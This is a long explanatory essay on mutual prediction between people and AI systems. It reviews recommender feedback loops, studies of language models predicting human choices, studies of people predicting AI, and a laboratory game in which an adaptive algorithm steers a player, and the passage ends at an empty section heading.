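# Mutual prediction and co-evolution between humans and AI systems

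## What it means for people and AI systems to predict each other

Mutual prediction is a relationship in which each party acts on a model of what the other will do, like that between two chess players or a shepherd and a sheepdog. People now have this relationship with AI systems. They guess what a chatbot will answer or which road a navigation app will suggest and act accordingly, while the systems use models that engineers have fitted to people's past behavior. Researchers call this human-AI co-evolution when it goes on long enough for each side to change the other. Much of the interest in the subject comes from the question of whether a system, or the company behind it, ends up in charge if the system can predict people better than they can predict it.

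A music app *predicts*, from a listener's past listening, which song she will most likely play to the end. It *acts* by playing that song and *observes* that she skips it after ten seconds. It then *updates* so that similar songs come up less often, either at once if it keeps a running profile of her, or later when the company retrains the underlying model. The listener goes through the same steps, though she probably wouldn't describe them that way. She predicts that if she lets a ballad play, the app will play more of them. She doesn't want a whole evening of ballads, so she skips one even though she rather likes it. She then observes what the app plays next and updates her idea of how it works, deciding perhaps that one skip is enough or that it takes three.

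The app records the skip but not the reason, so it counts the skip against a song she likes. She can also only skip what the app plays, so its record of her taste partly reflects its own earlier guesses. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the thing predicted, and predictions in loops like this one are often performative.

### Loewith's hypothesis

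Chloe Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, makes a general claim about such relationships. The paper belongs to Antikythera, a peer-reviewed journal for the philosophy of computation that runs alongside a book series from MIT Press. It began as a project at a summer studio in London, which Antikythera's *Cognitive Infrastructures* (2024) credits to two people, one from a Cambridge master's course in the ethics of AI and one a senior AI researcher at Google. (Google Research's *Winnie Street* page counts the paper among Street's own publications, so Loewith probably did not work alone.)

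Loewith starts from ecology, where organisms that share a niche depend on each other to different degrees and form symbiotic, predatory or competitive relationships. She hypothesises that mutual prediction is "a defining factor" in which kind of relationship forms, how power is distributed within it, and how stable it is. These are separate claims, and one could be true without the others. For example, a hare may have an excellent model of a fox and still get eaten. Such models help the relationship last by keeping hares from dying out, but they don't give hares much power.

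Loewith argues that people have generally been better at predicting the animals they domesticated, the plants they eat and the tools they made than these have been at predicting people. A farmer knows roughly when a ewe will lamb and what she will do when the gate opens, while the ewe can predict little about the farmer beyond when she will be fed, and a tool such as a hammer can't predict anything. On this account, AI is the first entity people have met that may come to predict them, including their thoughts, feelings and plans, better than they can predict it.

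To compare cases, Loewith sets up a scale of predictive ability. It runs from prediction by rules, such as knowing that pressing 2 on a phone menu always leads to billing, to a capacity for mindreading, which she labels speculative. She uses this scale for both axes of a map, one showing how well people can predict the AI and the other how well the AI can predict people. Each past, present or imagined relationship is a point on the map. People have the predictive advantage where their score is higher, and Loewith describes the current state overall in this way. That state may give way to an equilibrium, in which neither side out-predicts the other, or to one in which AI systems out-predict people.

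An equilibrium can sit anywhere along the map's diagonal, which the three situations don't show. Two parties who know nothing about each other are in equilibrium, and so are two who can finish each other's sentences, but these relationships probably don't have much in common. So if the hypothesis is to explain stability, the level of prediction on both sides ought to matter as well as the gap between them.

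A harder problem is that something can shape human behavior without predicting it. In its summary of the project, Antikythera asks how wheat, which has no mind or intentions, has shaped human evolution in return, and grants that species without complex cognition can profoundly influence species that have it. Wheat predicts nothing, yet farming peoples arranged their year around it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar evidence from experiments with very simple bots. A small fraction of bots acting partly at random improved human coordination on a network. Bots that always cooperated, which requires no model of anyone, helped to sustain cooperation among people who might otherwise have defected.

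Loewith can answer some of this. She calls prediction a defining factor, which leaves room for others. Wheat also has influence but not power, because it has no goals for its influence to serve. The bots are a harder case, because the experimenters who wrote them did have goals and presumably some expectation of how people would react. Any predictive advantage in those experiments belonged to the experimenters. The same may be true of almost every commercial system. When the dating app Tinder, one of the examples in Antikythera's summary, shapes what its users do and want, the predicting party could be the algorithm or the firm that set its objective.

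### Loops with outcomes nobody intended

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) starts with the interactions between people and machines and examines their effects on society, with no prior thesis about who predicts whom. It defines human-AI coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, driven by a feedback loop. People's choices produce data, companies train models on the data, and the models shape people's next choices, which go into the next round of training.

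Pedreschi and colleagues' main example is the recommender, which they define as any AI system that suggests things to people according to their preferences or requests, from shopping sites to route planners and text generators. Librarians and friends have always made recommendations, but the paper argues that AI has magnified five features of the practice. Recommenders are everywhere online, they are more persuasive because they are personal, they leave a lasting record of suggestions and choices, companies can retrain them quickly with little human oversight, and the number of interactions makes the whole system complex.

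Many effects of these loops are unintended. In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey with narrow, hilly streets. Residents could not get out of their driveways. Each suggestion made sense for the driver who received it, but many drivers received the same one. Such apps compute routes from travel times, which depend on where drivers went and therefore on earlier suggestions.

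Leonia does not by itself count against the idea that better prediction brings power. A defender of the idea could say that the apps predicted drivers well but traffic badly, and that an app with a better model of traffic would have avoided the mess. That reply is available after any failure, which is a reason to be careful with it. A theoretical result that Pedreschi and colleagues take from Jiang and co-workers, who modelled a recommender with perfect accuracy, also weighs against it. This "oracle" made a user's interests degenerate quickly, and adding randomness to the user's choices or enlarging the pool of items slowed the decline. The result concerns an idealised user and may not describe any real platform. Still, it separates two kinds of prediction, since a system can predict perfectly what someone will choose next without predicting at all where a long series of such choices will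 take them.

The empirical evidence is thinner. On a music platform, Fleder and co-workers found that users who received recommendations bought more, and that their purchases were more similar in variety. But the study was observational, and Pedreschi and colleagues warn that it is hard to establish causes with such studies. They add that the available data usually show what users chose at one moment but not what the platform had suggested just before. Outsiders also don't know how often companies retrain their systems. To observe the full feedback loop, a researcher would need records of the suggestion, the reaction and the retraining at every round, which platforms rarely release.

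Pedreschi and colleagues adapt a question from Marx, asking who owns the "means of recommendation". They answer that a few large companies do, and that these companies calibrate their recommenders for profit. This rivals, or at least complicates, Loewith's explanation. Prediction may give companies their power over users, or companies may predict well because they already own the platform, the data and the right to change the algorithm. In the second case, a user who learned to predict the app perfectly would gain little.

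### In what sense this is evolution

Biological evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection, and something similar happens to AI systems. Developers build many variants of a design, drop most of them and carry the rest into the next version, and users keep some products and abandon others. Han and colleagues suggest treating training on human feedback as cultural selection on AI. In this training, people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the better-rated ones. People's habits, skills and expectations also shift, mostly within a lifetime and without genetic change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) uses "coevolution" in an explicitly limited sense, for a sequence in which institutions shape AI development, AI changes society and the economy, and institutions then adapt and shape the next round of development.

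Co-evolution here means repeated mutual change, with developers and users selecting among designs. *Socioduality* (2026), a framework for studying single episodes between a person and an AI system, points out that an exchange need not produce any lasting change, though many exchanges together may. Skipping one ballad on a music app is an interaction, but it would be co-evolution if skips had retrained the app many times and its listeners had meanwhile stopped sitting through slow openings.

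Human-AI co-adaptation "resembles" biological evolution, as Han and colleagues write, but differs from it in several ways, including how traits are inherited. Metacast's *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means*, an interview with the Oxford professor Christopher Summerfield, discusses how one episode of training passes whatever happened in it to the next. That is closer to Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire in life, than to Darwin, since a parent's memories do not pass to the children. Humans and AI also change at different speeds. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of the joint evolution of two populations, generally lets AI behaviour adjust to whatever type grows best under current conditions, while the resulting transitions can take several human generations.

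Another limit of that model, acknowledged in its own discussion, is that the organisations that develop and deploy AI mediate the selection. Companies decide which models survive, whereas nobody decides which wild foxes breed. The breeding of dogs or wheat, where Loewith started, is therefore a closer biological comparison. The difference is that here the breeders are changing along with what they breed, and may be easier to predict.

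The definition also shouldn't require conflict. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026), a sister project from the same London studio, stresses the arms race, in which each side's adaptation provokes a counter-move. Some human-AI loops work like that, but others involve no contest. The music app, for example, is meant to play music the listener enjoys, which is also what she wants. Some biologists use a much stricter standard. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* examines whether people and AI are heading for a transition that creates a new, higher-level unit of selection, rather than just a change in how information is stored and passed on. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a composite with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to count as a single thinker. The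 music app comes nowhere near meeting either standard, and neither is needed to examine who has power in the relationship.

### Two meanings of control

In the loops described above, "power" and "control" can refer to two different things. A party has *control over the outcome* to the degree that its own goals determine the result of the interaction. It has the *ability to change course* to the degree that it can notice how the interaction is affecting it and then change the interaction or leave.

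A person can control the outcome and still be unable to change course. Suppose a man has relied on a navigation app for ten years. He chooses the destinations and the app gets him there on time, but he no longer knows the roads. If the app began to send him past certain shops, or added five minutes to his trip to keep traffic off a congested bridge, he would not notice, and if he did, he could not find his own way home. The reverse can also happen. A listener may notice her playlist getting duller, fail to improve it by skipping songs, and cancel her subscription. She did not get the outcome she wanted, but she could see what was happening and leave. The people in the driveways of Leonia had neither kind of control, because they noticed the traffic but could not stop it by cancelling an account.

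The distinction matters most when the loop changes what a person wants. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, recommendations shape later preferences. A user may then get exactly what he now wants from a system that helped make him want it. He does well on the test of control over the outcome, but it isn't clear that he should. Whether his goals are still "his own" may not have a clear answer, but one can ask whether he could have foreseen the change and stopped it.

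Prediction could affect each kind of control differently. A party with a better model of the other might get its way more often, which would support Loewith. But it might also get its way every time and be unable to tell where the interactions are leading, like the oracle recommender. The number of parties may matter too. *Adversarial Dynamics in Centralized Versus Decentralized Intelligent Systems* uses a simulation to study how a large number of independent agents, modeled on a leaderless protest movement, can adapt together against a central algorithm that predicts them in order to stop them coordinating. Agents that are predictable individually may not be predictable as a group. Each case therefore has to be examined separately to determine whether the party that predicts better also controls the outcome, and whether the other party can still change course.

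## How accurately each side predicts the other

Loewith's view that people currently predict AI systems better than the systems predict them can be tested. Some studies measure how well language models predict people's choices and answers, and others measure how well people predict whether an AI system will succeed. The results come in several units, and one of the best-known numbers is easy to misread, so the scoring needs explaining first.

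### What counts as a good score

A score for predicting individuals means little without a comparison to both chance and a simple statistical rule, such as always picking the most common answer. Suppose a program correctly predicts 70% of a woman's answers to a questionnaire in which every question has two possible answers. Random guessing would average 50%. But if nine people in ten give the same answer to each question, a program with no information about her would average about 90% by always picking the common one.

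People also don't always answer the same question the same way. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and had a language model predict the first set of answers. The scores below, from a 2026 revision of the study, cover 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. The last column divides each score by the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

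| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model given the person's demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Language model given a two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

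The original 2024 result became known in the form used in the last column. As *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) summarises it, the simulated people replicated survey answers 85% as accurately as the real people replicated their own. If people repeat 79.5% of their answers, the simulations got about 68% of answers right, not 85%. The scale also makes weak predictors look better than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. On a more demanding scale, where that rule scores 0 and people's own consistency scores 100, the interview-based simulations would score 50.

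A good model could in principle predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them, though none of the simulations in this study did. If someone says yes to a question with a probability of 0.8 each time they hear it, two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a program that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

Counting correct answers also ignores how confident the predictor was, so studies of choices in experiments often use the *negative log-likelihood*. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, averaged over all choices. Lower scores are better. With two options, a model that always gives each 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives 90% to the option the person picks scores 0.11.

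### A language model trained on psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to predict human choices in general. The paper's dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made over ten million choices. Each participant's session is written out as plain text. In one experiment, the text explains that there are two slot machines, then lists which button the participant pressed each time and how many points she got.

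Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on general text, by training it further on these texts. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added small trainable components with 0.15% as many parameters. Only the participants' choices counted towards the error during training, so Centaur learned to predict which button a person would press next, given the instructions and everything that had happened in the session so far.

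In the basic test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict the choices of the tenth of participants they had held back from training. Centaur scored 0.44 (lower is better), against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It beat those models in all but one experiment. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. (These are geometric means, and the number of options varies between experiments.) Centaur is a clear improvement over decades of specialised modelling, but it still fails to predict a good deal of what people do.

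In that test the model always saw a participant's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some tasks alone, feeding its own choices back to it. On a slot-machine task it earned about as much as people do. On another task, where some people plan ahead and others repeat whichever choice was last rewarded, its simulated players showed the same mixture of strategies, so it had reproduced differences between people as well as their average behavior. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted human players with 64% accuracy and artificial players with only 35%. Human participants in the original study had shown a similar pattern.

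They also tried experiments that were missing from the training data:

- **A new cover story.** Psych-101 has a task in which players take spaceships to other planets in search of treasure. In the test version they flew on magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and the specialised model 0.61.
- **A new structure.** The training data had slot-machine tasks with two options and some with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-option task Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the specialised model 0.98.
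- **A new domain.** Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning. On items based on the American law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

These tests differ a lot in how new they are. The magic carpet task is not very new, because the carpet behaves like the spaceship. The logic items are newer, but Binz and colleagues had no specialised model to compare with there, so the result shows only that the fine-tuning helped. The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), adds six more unfamiliar experiments, including moral decisions and economic games, and reports that Centaur did well on all of them. It also reports that Centaur's uncertainty about each choice explained 58% of the variance in people's response times, compared with 38% for the cognitive models.

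### Tests with the instructions removed

Several critics suspect that Centaur gets its scores in the wrong way. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. In one version they removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each turn. In another they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. In a third they removed everything except the sequence of buttons the participant had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two of the four when it saw only the buttons.

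Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate. They also found that it did best with the original text, so it was making some use of the context. Their test with false instructions is limited evidence about how well Centaur predicts people, because the choices it had to predict came from people who had read the real instructions. A model that followed the false instruction to answer J would have predicted these people worse, even though it had understood the text better.

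Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and examined eight of them on 27 experiments, measuring how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained when they removed parts of the text. Without the instructions, 84% of it remained. When they also blanked out what the participant had seen and the feedback she got, writing "a shape" in place of a particular shape, the models did slightly worse than guessing. So past button presses alone were not enough to beat guessing on average, even if they were enough on a few tasks. This result calls for caution because the models had at most 14 billion parameters, a fifth of Centaur's size, and because text full of blanks is unlike anything they saw in training, which may account for some of the drop.

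All fourteen models beat the best language model in the study that had no training on human choices when predicting new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101. Much of what these models learn seems to be how people behave in particular kinds of experiment. Oh and Gobet also point out that no participant in Psych-101 appears in more than one experiment. Researchers therefore can't use it to test whether a model given a person's gambling choices can predict how the same person will share money.

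The news article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* also reports outright failures. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and that it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. If this secondhand account is right, Centaur's predictions can be badly wrong even in a task where any person would find human performance easy to judge.

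Other objections concern explanation. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) holds that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, completing a story about somebody in a psychology study, while granting that it may keep getting better at this. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching human behavior shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. Centaur could still predict people well if all of these objections are right, since accurate prediction doesn't require a theory of cognition. The lack of a mechanism matters more in new situations, where there is no record of similar choices to draw on.

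### Simulating particular people

Centaur's only information about a participant is the choices she has made in one session. Park and colleagues instead used an AI voice interviewer to talk to each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours. It asked for their life story and their views on current issues, with follow-up questions that depended on the answers. Participants then completed surveys, a personality test, five games for real money and five short experiments. To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5, in the revised study) that person's transcript or survey answers and told it to respond as the person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the material it was given.

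Demographics barely helped the model predict individuals' answers. Given details such as a participant's age, race, gender and politics, it got 60.4% of her answers right, about one point more than always guessing the most common answer would. These simulations agreed with a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. Park and colleagues were repeating a test by Peng and co-workers, who had also found that simulations failed to tell individuals apart and tended towards demographic stereotypes. When the model had the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person more often than with the generic simulation.

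The interview helped because participants had more or less stated the answer to about one question in ten, and had given some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. A conventional statistical method that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions reached 72.6%, practically the same as the best simulation. The language model's advantage is that it needs no such answers, so researchers can use it for questions they haven't yet asked anyone.

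The model failed to predict choices in the money games, which included dividing a sum with a stranger and deciding whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. The simulations overestimated how much people maximise their earnings, and two hours of life story did not correct this. Participants' choices were consistent, correlating at 0.90 with the ones they made two weeks later, but the model couldn't infer these stable choices from what people had said about themselves.

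The simulations also had mixed success in predicting average behavior. Across the five experiments, they predicted well which effects would be large and which small, but they exaggerated the sizes, typically by a factor of about five. A researcher who used them to plan a study would recruit too few participants. The simulated people's opinions also matched their ideology more closely than real people's do.

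Predicting a group's average answers doesn't require interviewing anyone. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a population group's answers divide among the options. On questions held out of its training, the system was only slightly more accurate than simpler methods. Its predictions were off by 4.5 percentage points, meaning that 4.5% of respondents would have to switch answers for the predicted and real results to match. A statistical model based on demographics was off by 5.1 points, and using the national result for every group was off by 5.6. On opinion surveys, the system got the direction of differences between groups right about 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model.

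### How well people predict AI

The best direct comparison of how people predict humans and AI is *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 119 students in Zurich played Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. After 30 practice rounds, the students watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI program and 20 by an experienced human. Each recording stopped between half and three-quarters of the way through, and the students guessed whether the landing would succeed. They earned money for correct guesses but got no feedback along the way. The researchers had chosen the recordings so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

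The students predicted correctly about 68% of the time for the human pilot and 59% for the AI. The gap appeared for both successful and failed landings, and telling the students who was flying made no real difference. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to flying style. People tend to steady the ship above the pad and then descend. The AI, which had learned by trial and error, often came down outside the flags and slid across the ground into place, which looks like the start of a crash to someone who expects a human landing.

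The students predicted the AI's results with 59% accuracy, which Kandul and colleagues compare favorably with a coin toss. Their footnote adds that simply guessing "success" every time would have scored 60%. The students had picked up some information, because they predicted success more often for landings that did succeed, but they were no more accurate overall than a person who knew only the AI's success rate would have been.

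The students didn't notice this gap and thought they had predicted the AI and the human equally well. Those who had landed more ships were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. This matters for the ability to change course, because a supervisor who overestimates how well they can predict a machine has little reason to ask for a better view of what it is doing. The study covered only one game and one kind of program, and with feedback, students might have learned to recognise the sliding landing quite quickly.

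People usually have to judge from a few answers what else a chatbot can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such judgments. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Most pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, since people don't expect a model to be better at arithmetic because it knows about a television sitcom. When people did revise, they followed patterns that make sense when judging humans. For example, they lowered their estimates for hard questions after seeing a mistake on an easy one, but changed them little after seeing an easy question answered correctly.

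Language models don't always follow these patterns. People who saw Llama 2 correctly work out a quantity in an economics problem raised their expectations for its arithmetic, but it then failed a plain arithmetic question. Vafa and colleagues show that this mismatch can make a better model worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it handle advanced calculus will trust it with basic calculus too, and get wrong answers to questions she would never have asked the first model.

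Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well their actual performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 ranked first for a user who relies on a model when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, but last for a cautious user who requires 99%. I would not put much weight on the ranking, because the differences at the 99% threshold are small (0.379 for GPT-4, 0.392 for the best model) and the expectations were estimated by a small language model trained on the survey. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models make fewer elementary mistakes, so people who expect a correct answer are right more often, but they may not have become better at spotting the exceptions. If a model is right 98% of the time, someone who always trusts it predicts its performance with 98% accuracy but misses every error.

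The small model used in the estimation method, BERT, could predict fairly well which answers would change people's minds about an AI, so an AI system was predicting how people predict AI systems. GPT-4, given ten examples in its prompt, did considerably worse than BERT, which was trained on thousands.

### Whether people have the advantage now

None of these studies had people and an AI system predict each other under the same conditions, and 73% accuracy on survey answers can't be compared with 59% on moon landings. Still, the comparisons with simple rules give a rough idea of how well each side predicts the other.

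Neither side is clearly better at predicting the other's *average behavior*. Language models predict survey results for whole groups fairly well, but they exaggerate the results of experiments. People can learn how often an AI system succeeds from its record, if one exists. The students in Zurich had no record to look at, and their predictions were no more accurate than predictions based on one would have been.

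The claim of a human advantage looks weakest for predicting one individual's next choice. Centaur beats specialised psychological models at this in familiar experiments, and a model given a long interview with a person predicts their attitudes much better than guessing the most common answer does. The students predicting the AI pilot couldn't beat an equally crude rule. Loewith could reply that users are the wrong people to test. A developer can run a copy of a model on a question before anyone else asks it, and nobody can do that with a person. This is a real advantage, but only for people who have a copy and the time to test it, and most chatbot users have neither.

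Both sides predict badly in new situations. Models trained on human choices lose much of their advantage in unfamiliar experiments, and knowing someone's life story didn't help predict what she would do with real money. People base their expectations of language models on human abilities, and the models don't always meet those expectations. Neither the lunar lander study nor the work on chatbot answers gives much support to the view that people are still ahead here because they can reason about a strange situation while a model can only match it to old ones, though that view may be right.

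The claim is therefore inaccurate as a general description of the present. It is plausible for developers with access to their own systems, and for simple tools that follow rules. For an ordinary user and a current language model, the evidence tends to support the opposite in familiar situations and is too limited to support a conclusion in others. Loewith's scale ranks kinds of prediction, up to reading someone's mind, so she could accept every number here and still maintain that people are capable of the higher kinds. She would then need to show that the higher kinds produce better predictions of AI, which they did not in the lunar lander study.

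## A laboratory game in which a machine steers a person

Measuring which side gets its way when a person and a machine keep adjusting to each other takes more than accuracy scores. A researcher has to know exactly what each side's goal is, which is almost never possible with a real app and its users. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) assigned the goals themselves. They had people play a small computer game against a learning algorithm, in three experiments with 20 people each. The data are from 2020, and they published the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

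In one experiment, the algorithm moved play to the point where its own score was best, even though people were making the best choices available to them. Chasnov and colleagues describe this as "effectively controlling the human's actions" in the abstract of the journal version.

### The rules of the game

Participants saw a black bar on a screen, with instructions to keep it as small as possible. They moved a cursor sideways, which set a number h between −1 at the left edge of the window and +1 at the right edge. The algorithm set a second number, m, which did not appear on the screen. The height of the bar depended on both numbers through a *cost function*, a formula for how badly a player is doing:

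person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The machine had a cost function of its own, which the screen did not show:

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person would do best at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, where the first formula gives 0, and the machine would do best at h = 0 and m = 0. Neither player can reach its best point alone, because each controls only one number. Some changes help both players, and others help one at the other's expense.

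### Equilibria and policies

Game theory has names for the outcomes where such a game can settle. Suppose a tenant decides how far to open her windows and her landlord sets the heating. She wants fresh air without getting cold, and he wants a low fuel bill without frozen pipes. The tenant's *best response* to a heating setting is the window position she likes most at that setting, and the landlord likewise has a best response to each window position. At a *Nash equilibrium*, each is playing a best response to the other, so neither gains by changing alone. Both might still prefer a different combination of window position and heating setting.

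Now suppose the tenant notices that the landlord turns up the heating whenever her flat gets cold. She can open the windows wider, because she knows that more heat will follow. The result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the tenant is the leader, who takes the other's response into account, and the landlord is the follower, who only responds. The landlord may then form his own view of how she reacts to the heating, and both may keep revising their behavior and their views of each other. If this process settles, they have *consistent conjectures*. Each does as well as possible given a belief about how the other would react to a small change, and both beliefs are correct.

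The landlord can also take the lead by committing to a *policy*, a rule for how he will respond to each of her actions. He could announce that he will turn the heating down a notch for every window she opens. She can still open them, and she still acts in her own interest, but with the right rule it is best for her to keep them shut. The result is a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*.

In the cursor game these ideas lead to four different places. The costs come from putting each pair of numbers into the two formulas.

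| Outcome | Machine's policy | h and m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | m stays at −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | m = h | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | m ≈ 1.35h | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, machine leads | m = (5/11)h | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### A machine that follows the cursor

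At the Nash equilibrium, the person and the machine are each making their best response to the other. If m is fixed, the person's cost is a U-shaped curve in h. It is lowest where its slope, h − m/3 + 2/15, equals zero, so the person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15. If h is fixed, the slope of the machine's cost is m − h, so the machine's best response is m = h. Both conditions hold only when h and m are −0.2.

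In experiment 1, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly changing m a little in the direction that lowered its cost. In this game, that meant closing a fixed fraction of the gap between m and the cursor sixty times a second. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven fractions in random order, and each participant played each one twice, for 40 seconds each time. With a fraction of 0, the machine held m at −0.2. With 0.003, it closed about a sixth of the gap per second, and with 1, it copied the cursor instantly.

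Because the machine copies the person instantly, m always equals h, and the person's cost becomes (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The person is now the leader, perhaps without knowing that there is another player. Her cost drops from 0.144 to 0.080, and the machine's stays at 0.020.

Participants behaved much as the theory predicts. When the machine did not move, their average position was statistically indistinguishable from −0.2 and clearly different from 0.2. When it copied them instantly, the reverse was true.

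The machine's speed matters because it affects what the person can learn by moving the cursor. With a slow machine, she finds the best spot for the current value of m before m has moved much. The machine then drifts towards her and she adjusts again, until they settle at the Nash equilibrium. With a fast machine, each small movement shows her the combined effect of her own move and the machine's response. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who simply followed the slope of her cost at the current m would have ended up in the same place at every speed. In their simulation, a player who nudges the cursor, waits and compares the results reproduces the shift without needing a theory of the opponent.

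People also tend towards Nash equilibria when the other player is a person. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks, and pairs of players mostly ended at the Nash solution. Individuals who played both sides, using both hands, found the cooperative solution instead.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated experiment 1 with games in which the person, the machine or both moved in two dimensions. Each version had 30 participants. The participants again ended near the Nash equilibrium with a slow machine and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with a fast one, and their costs fell as the machine got faster.

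The machine did best when it reacted at a middle speed. Its optimum lay between the two equilibria, so its cost was close to zero when play settled about halfway between them. The original game has the same layout, since the line from (−0.2, −0.2) to (0.2, 0.2) passes through (0, 0). A designer who cared only about the machine's cost could therefore get much of what she wanted by choosing how quickly the machine reacts, without a model of the person. This depends on where the optimum lies, and in another game the machine's best speed might be the slowest or the fastest.

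Isa and colleagues showed another 30 people a grid of 49 shaded dots indicating the cost at positions near the cursor, instead of the cost at the cursor alone. These participants ended closer to the Nash equilibrium, which is the worse one for the person, and at the middle speed their costs went up. The grid was accurate for the current value of m, but m changed as soon as the cursor moved, so a participant who headed for the lightest dot could find it darker on arrival.

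### A machine that models the person

In experiment 2, the machine estimated how the person would react to it. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs. In one trial of each pair the machine used the policy m = Lh, where L is the slope, and in the other it added a small constant to that policy. The machine recorded where the person settled each time. The change in h between the two trials, divided by the change in m, estimated the slope of the person's own policy. The machine then calculated its best policy against a person with that slope and used it for the next pair of trials. It did this ten times, starting from m = h.

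According to the theory, when the machine's policy is m = h, the person's slope is −0.2, meaning the person settles 0.2 lower if the machine's number is higher by 1. The machine's best policy against such a person is m = (7/6)h. If the person kept responding the same way, this policy would reduce the machine's cost slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0195.

But she doesn't keep to it, because the machine's policy has changed. Moving the cursor to the right now brings a larger m, which she needs because her ideal value is 0.7. So she moves right, from 0.20 to about 0.24, although the machine's model predicted she would move slightly left. By the game's formulas, the machine's cost rises to 0.0305, while hers falls from 0.080 to 0.071. In the next pair of trials, the machine again measures her behavior correctly and raises its slope. Each time, the gap between its slope and the final value of (√41 −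 1)/4, or about 1.35, roughly halves.

The machine's estimates of people's policies did not differ significantly from the theoretical values in any round. By the end, the slopes of both players' policies matched the prediction for consistent conjectures, but their positions lay between the Stackelberg equilibrium and the predicted point, and differed significantly from both. As predicted, the person's cost fell and the machine's rose.

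### A machine that adjusts its own policy

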